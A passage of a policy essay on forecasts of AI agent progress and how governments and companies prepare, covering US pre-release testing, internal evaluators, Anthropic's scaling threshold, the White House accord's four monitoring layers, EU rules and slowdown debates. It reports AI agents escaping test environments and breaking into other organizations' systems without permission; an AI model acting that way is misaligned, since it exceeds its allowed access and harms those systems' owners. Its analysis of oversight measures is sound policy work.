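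About two-thirds of the shift therefore came from measurements of the pace of progress, although some of the apparent speedup came from METR changing its tasks in January. The other third came from Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6. His judgment may have been sensible, but nobody can yet measure what horizon an automated coder needs, and the next impressive or disappointing model could easily change his judgment again.

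The project changed its forecasts in November because METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speedup that the project had forecast in August to be very unlikely. Forecasters should change their forecasts a lot after such a surprise, provided the speedup was real. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together.

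How much forecasters should revise their estimates after METR's findings depends on how easily other causes could have produced the same findings. Suppose they give a 20% chance that AI is starting to transform AI research. If the findings are ten times as likely in that case as otherwise, the chance should rise to 71%. If a late gain from reinforcement learning could often produce similar findings, so that they are only twice as likely, it should rise to 33%. Outsiders can't tell which ratio is more accurate without the redacted evidence.

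These arguments are possible because the project explains its revisions in more detail than most forecasters do. But its central dates have changed too much to plan around. A government that had prepared for Kokotajlo's date as it stood at the start of 2026 would have lost about a year and a half of its expected time by April, and more by November.

The 2027 forecast will soon be due, but it may be hard to judge. Its milestone depends on whether a company would choose its AI or the world's best researchers working without AI, a choice no company is likely to face. Unless forecasters agree beforehand on an observable test, such as whether an AI company's progress continues when its researchers stop contributing, they could still disagree at the end of 2027 about whether the forecast came true.

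## What governments and companies are doing to prepare

Most preparations so far respond to a particular model or accident, and few depend on a forecast of when general-purpose agents will arrive. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and by early June President Trump had signed an executive order about such models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, six companies signed a White House accord that covers this kind of accident.

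### Watching the models

The US government now tries to examine the strongest models before the public can use them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to write a set of classified tests that measure how well models hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which officials help choose.

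The partners can include operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find flaws in their own systems before criminals have a model as good. The scheme assumes only that the next model might be much better at hacking than the last, as Mythos was, so it doesn't rely on a forecast. It also does little to slow AI down, since time horizons grow by only about a fifth in 30 days at the recent pace. Even if progress stalled and the tests found little, they would cost little.

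The order rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It got approval for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because no company that saw what happened to Anthropic would treat a government request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

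The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether companies may share their models with other governments. In the Center's analysis, Conner also warns that a president could use secret rules to hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, or to give one political party early access before an election.

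Most of these critics still want the government to have some power over model releases. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if it disclosed the decision and courts could review it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the current system the "worst version" of licensing because officials act arbitrarily and after the fact, but agrees that they should be able to block unsafe releases. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order has the right structure and should be mandatory.

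The case for a mandatory scheme is that a voluntary one can miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. It adds that storing sensitive details about models and security flaws on federal computers creates a new target for hackers.

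Others think the government has already gone too far. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said this kind of access shouldn't become the long-term default.

Publishing the framework would answer some of the objections on both sides. Nobody outside the scheme can tell whether officials apply a secret threshold consistently, and developers that haven't seen it can't build safeguards in time to meet it. The hacking tests could stay classified so developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

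The government also tests models under separate agreements. In May, the Commerce Department signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements, but these didn't require anyone to make the results public, according to the Congressional Research Service.

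All of this testing happens around release, so it can miss what a company does with a model it hasn't released. Evaluators who work inside the company can examine that. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR. Both companies can remove confidential information from what the evaluators publish.

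METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence of what this access achieves. In less than three months, it gave the public a credible estimate of how fast an AI company was progressing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Outside evaluators have been willing to disagree with the companies they review. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report didn't adequately support it. Such reviews would be useful even if AI stopped improving, because companies' claims about their existing models would still need checking. But evaluators can only get access with the company's consent, so a company with something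 serious to hide can choose not to invite them.

In the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its members are senior defense officials. Lawfare describes their job as forecasting how AI will develop, assessing adversaries' progress, and planning for systems as advanced as artificial general intelligence. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain that the committee must also write the Pentagon's policy for evaluating and governing such systems.

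The committee is the clearest case of lawmakers preparing for what AI may become rather than reacting to something it has just done, but its schedule is slow. The act became law on December 18, 2025, and the committee's report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027. Over those 13 months, time horizons would grow about 13-fold at the recent pace and almost fourfold at the older one. The committee has to meet only once a quarter, so at the recent pace the horizon could nearly double between meetings.

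The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 governments back, uses METR's time horizons as evidence of how quickly agents are improving. But none of the US orders and laws described here sets a threshold in hours. The June order uses hacking ability instead, which is closer to the harm that officials want to prevent.

### Acting at a threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up its own development, the danger Cotra worries about most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls it "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarizes the version in force since July, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two things are true:

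- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

In April, Anthropic clarified its definition of doubling the rate of progress because readers had found the wording unclear.

Anthropic and its reviewers now disagree about whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that it had "not yet" done so. Its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

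In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the policy's threshold. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

Part of the disagreement is about how to read the second condition. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. On Cotra's reading, Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the pace has doubled and AI is a plausible cause. On a stricter reading, AI alone would have to double the pace, so the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one if AI's share stayed at 80%.

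The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's average, twice the average is only 1.67 times the policy's baseline. METR's range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3, so even a clear definition wouldn't have settled the question.

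It is less clear what should happen when a model reaches the threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now relies more on regular risk reports, outside reviews and a published plan for safety work, so the threshold serves mainly as a warning to others.

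Supporters of such a threshold can reasonably say that a public warning is useful. Without the policy, METR would have had no agreed line to compare its findings against, and Anthropic would have had less reason to mention the subject to investors. The objection is that Anthropic is judging itself while it seeks investment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An outside body could decide instead, but it would need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

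California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all build on company policies, as GovAI points out. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can still rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its own policy.

The threshold requires almost nothing if AI never speeds up research, but it may give little warning if AI does. Anthropic's estimate changed from "not yet" to "imminently" in about three months, which is too little time to build much.

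### Limiting what agents can do

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the administration's term for AI. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. It has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure they don't get into computer systems in unintended ways.
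2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator does the same independently.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord's wording on unintended access came after a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed accidents of their own. Existing agents had already done what the accord's controls are meant to prevent, so those controls would be worth having even if AI never improved again.

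On December 3, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). They will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also "aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by the January date.

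The companies had auditors three months after signing the accord, whereas the EU AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Speed is the best argument for a voluntary agreement when the technology changes this fast. The accord also covers training, so it applies to models that a company uses only internally, which a check before release would not cover.

The main objection is that nobody can enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company hires its own auditors, who start a month before the standards are due, and the standards are the company's internal ones. A company could meet every deadline by setting a weak standard and having its auditor confirm compliance. Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed.

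There is also reason to doubt that companies will police themselves well. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed satisfied that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord allows for the measures to become law later, and the first audits, if published, should show whether that is necessary.

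The EU has adopted binding rules but delayed some of the most important ones. The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties, which include managing risks and letting people oversee the system, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in July moved the date to December 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

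Supporters of the delay argue that companies can't comply before the technical standards are ready. Without those standards, the rules would mostly produce paperwork. But over 16 months, the time horizons METR measures would grow about 20-fold at the recent pace and fivefold at the older one, so the agents subject to the rules in December 2027 may be very different from those that lawmakers had in mind.

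This matters less than it might, because the duties depend on what a system is used for, not how capable it is. A bank needs to be able to explain a refused loan whether a simple formula or a general-purpose agent made the decision. The duties would be just as useful if progress stalled. They do less about dangers that come from capability itself, which the Act addresses through separate rules for developers of the most powerful models.

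NIST, the US standards agency, began developing standards for agents in early 2026, including ways to identify agents and control what they may do. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, telling companies to limit agents' access and keep people accountable for what the agents do.

Identity matters because an agent often logs in with its user's password, so the company can't tell from its records whether the person or the agent deleted a file. If an AI travel-booking agent had its own identity, the company could let it read an employee's calendar and spend up to $500, but not open the payroll system. The company could also cut off the agent's access without locking out the employee.

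These measures work well for agents that access systems with permission. An agent that breaks in doesn't identify itself first, so companies still need the monitoring in the accord. Writing a standard and getting thousands of software makers to adopt it also takes years. Even if agents stopped improving, little of this work seems likely to be wasted, because companies already have many agents to keep track of.

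Governments have done much less together. In September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Even without guardrails, a channel could be useful if one country's agents broke into the other's systems by accident, because officials could explain quickly that it wasn't deliberate. Singapore has proposed a broader agreement, a UN framework convention on AI safety.

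### Slowing development

Anthropic's policy, the accord and the June order all let companies keep building more capable models as fast as they can. But in September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. His first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

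At the recent pace, the 50% horizon would grow from a work week to a work year in 20 months. A six-month halt would extend that to 26 months. Halving the pace would extend it to about 40 months and give companies and governments time to learn from each new generation of models. If a danger were only a few months away, however, the halt would provide more time.

The case for slowing AI development depends more on a forecast than the case for any other measure. If very capable agents are decades away, governments would have to maintain a slowdown for decades to get any benefit from it, and it would be pointless if AI's gains on long tasks had already stalled.

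Slowing AI development is difficult in practice because every serious competitor has to do it. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. A government could require them all to slow down, but Trump has promised not to "stifle" the technology.

A slowdown would also be hard to verify. Officials can see when a company releases a model, but they can't easily see how quickly its unreleased models are improving. Enforcing a slowdown would therefore require access similar to what METR has at Anthropic, but at every large developer and without the company's right to redact. That access takes time to arrange, so people who think a slowdown might be necessary have a reason to push for stronger evaluators now.

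Congress has begun to consider emergency powers. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Like if-then commitments, these powers would require little until officials use them, and they depend on officials getting a timely signal to act.

### Helping society adapt

The June order also contains the kind of resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. It also told the federal cybersecurity agency to give "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" easier access to defensive tools, in some cases including the most capable AI models.

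A clearinghouse can keep two groups from working on the same flaw while other programs go unchecked, and it can decide which repairs are most urgent. Forming one takes weeks, but the benefits arrive only when hospitals and utilities install the repairs, and small organizations often lack the staff to do so. A list of unrepaired flaws would also be extremely valuable to an attacker who stole it.

Almost nobody disputes that this work is worth doing, even if AI stops improving, but there is doubt about funding because the order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, and that it was unclear how agencies would pay for the extra help to states and local authorities.

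The administration is also trying to get agents into use quickly. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and requires those models to be reliable and controllable. Officials would learn what agents can and can't do by using them more widely, but agents would also gain access to more systems where a mistake could be serious.

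Workers get far less attention. The June order offers nothing to people whose jobs agents might take over, and the accord's four layers all deal with safety. These workers have to rely mostly on general programs. A US law of July 2025 extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to job-training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. Since April 2025, Singapore has offered lower- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for new ones.

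Neither program requires anyone to prove that AI caused the job loss, which would often be impossible. Both would be useful even if the trend stalled, because people lose their jobs for many other reasons. Unlike income support, retraining works only if there are jobs left that people can do better or more cheaply than agents. An accountant can retrain as a data analyst if agents take over bookkeeping, but that won't help much if agents can do most computer work.

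Income support also adjusts automatically. If a country with 100 million workers pays $6,000 to each person who loses a job to AI, the program costs $600 million when 0.1% of workers qualify and $60 billion when 10% do. The government doesn't have to predict how many will qualify, and it spends more only if more people do. But it needs a law, a working payment system, and a plan for raising the money beforehand in case the number is high.

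### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it assumes about agents | Time needed | Value if the trend stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Watching** | | | |
| US access before release | The next model may be a much better hacker | 60 days to design, then up to 30 days per model | Low, but so is the cost |
| Evaluators inside companies | Danger may appear before release | About three months for METR's assessment of Anthropic | Moderate: they can check claims about existing models |
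| Pentagon steering committee | Artificial general intelligence is worth planning for | 13 months from law to report | Low |
| **Acting at a threshold** | | | |
| Anthropic's "dramatically accelerated progress" | AI may speed up its own development | Immediate, if safeguards are ready | Low, at almost no cost |
| **Limiting risk** | | | |
| White House Accord | Agents may get into systems uninvited, as some have | Three to four months to set up, with no date for the first audit results | High |
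| EU duties for high-risk systems | Harm depends on how people use AI | More than six and a half years from proposal to application | High |
| Agent standards and identity | Companies will use many agents | Years | High |
| US and China dialogue | Accidents can cross borders | Unclear | Moderate |
| Slowing development | Very capable agents are near and dangerous | Months for a national law, probably longer for a treaty | None, at a high cost |
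| **Adapting** | | | |
| Cybersecurity clearinghouse and tools | Attackers will have capable AI | Weeks to form, years to repair systems | High |
| Retraining | Other jobs will remain | Weeks for a course, longer for a new program | High |
| Income support | Some people will lose their jobs | Months or years to legislate, then quick | High |

The case for the measures with the highest value in the last column doesn't depend on METR's chart, and several of them are short of money or behind schedule. Funding the clearinghouse would be a sensible next step however fast AI progresses. The chart matters more for evaluators and emergency powers. These would be of little use if progress stalls, but if the recent pace continues, a government that waits a year to arrange them would face agents with time horizons ten times as long.
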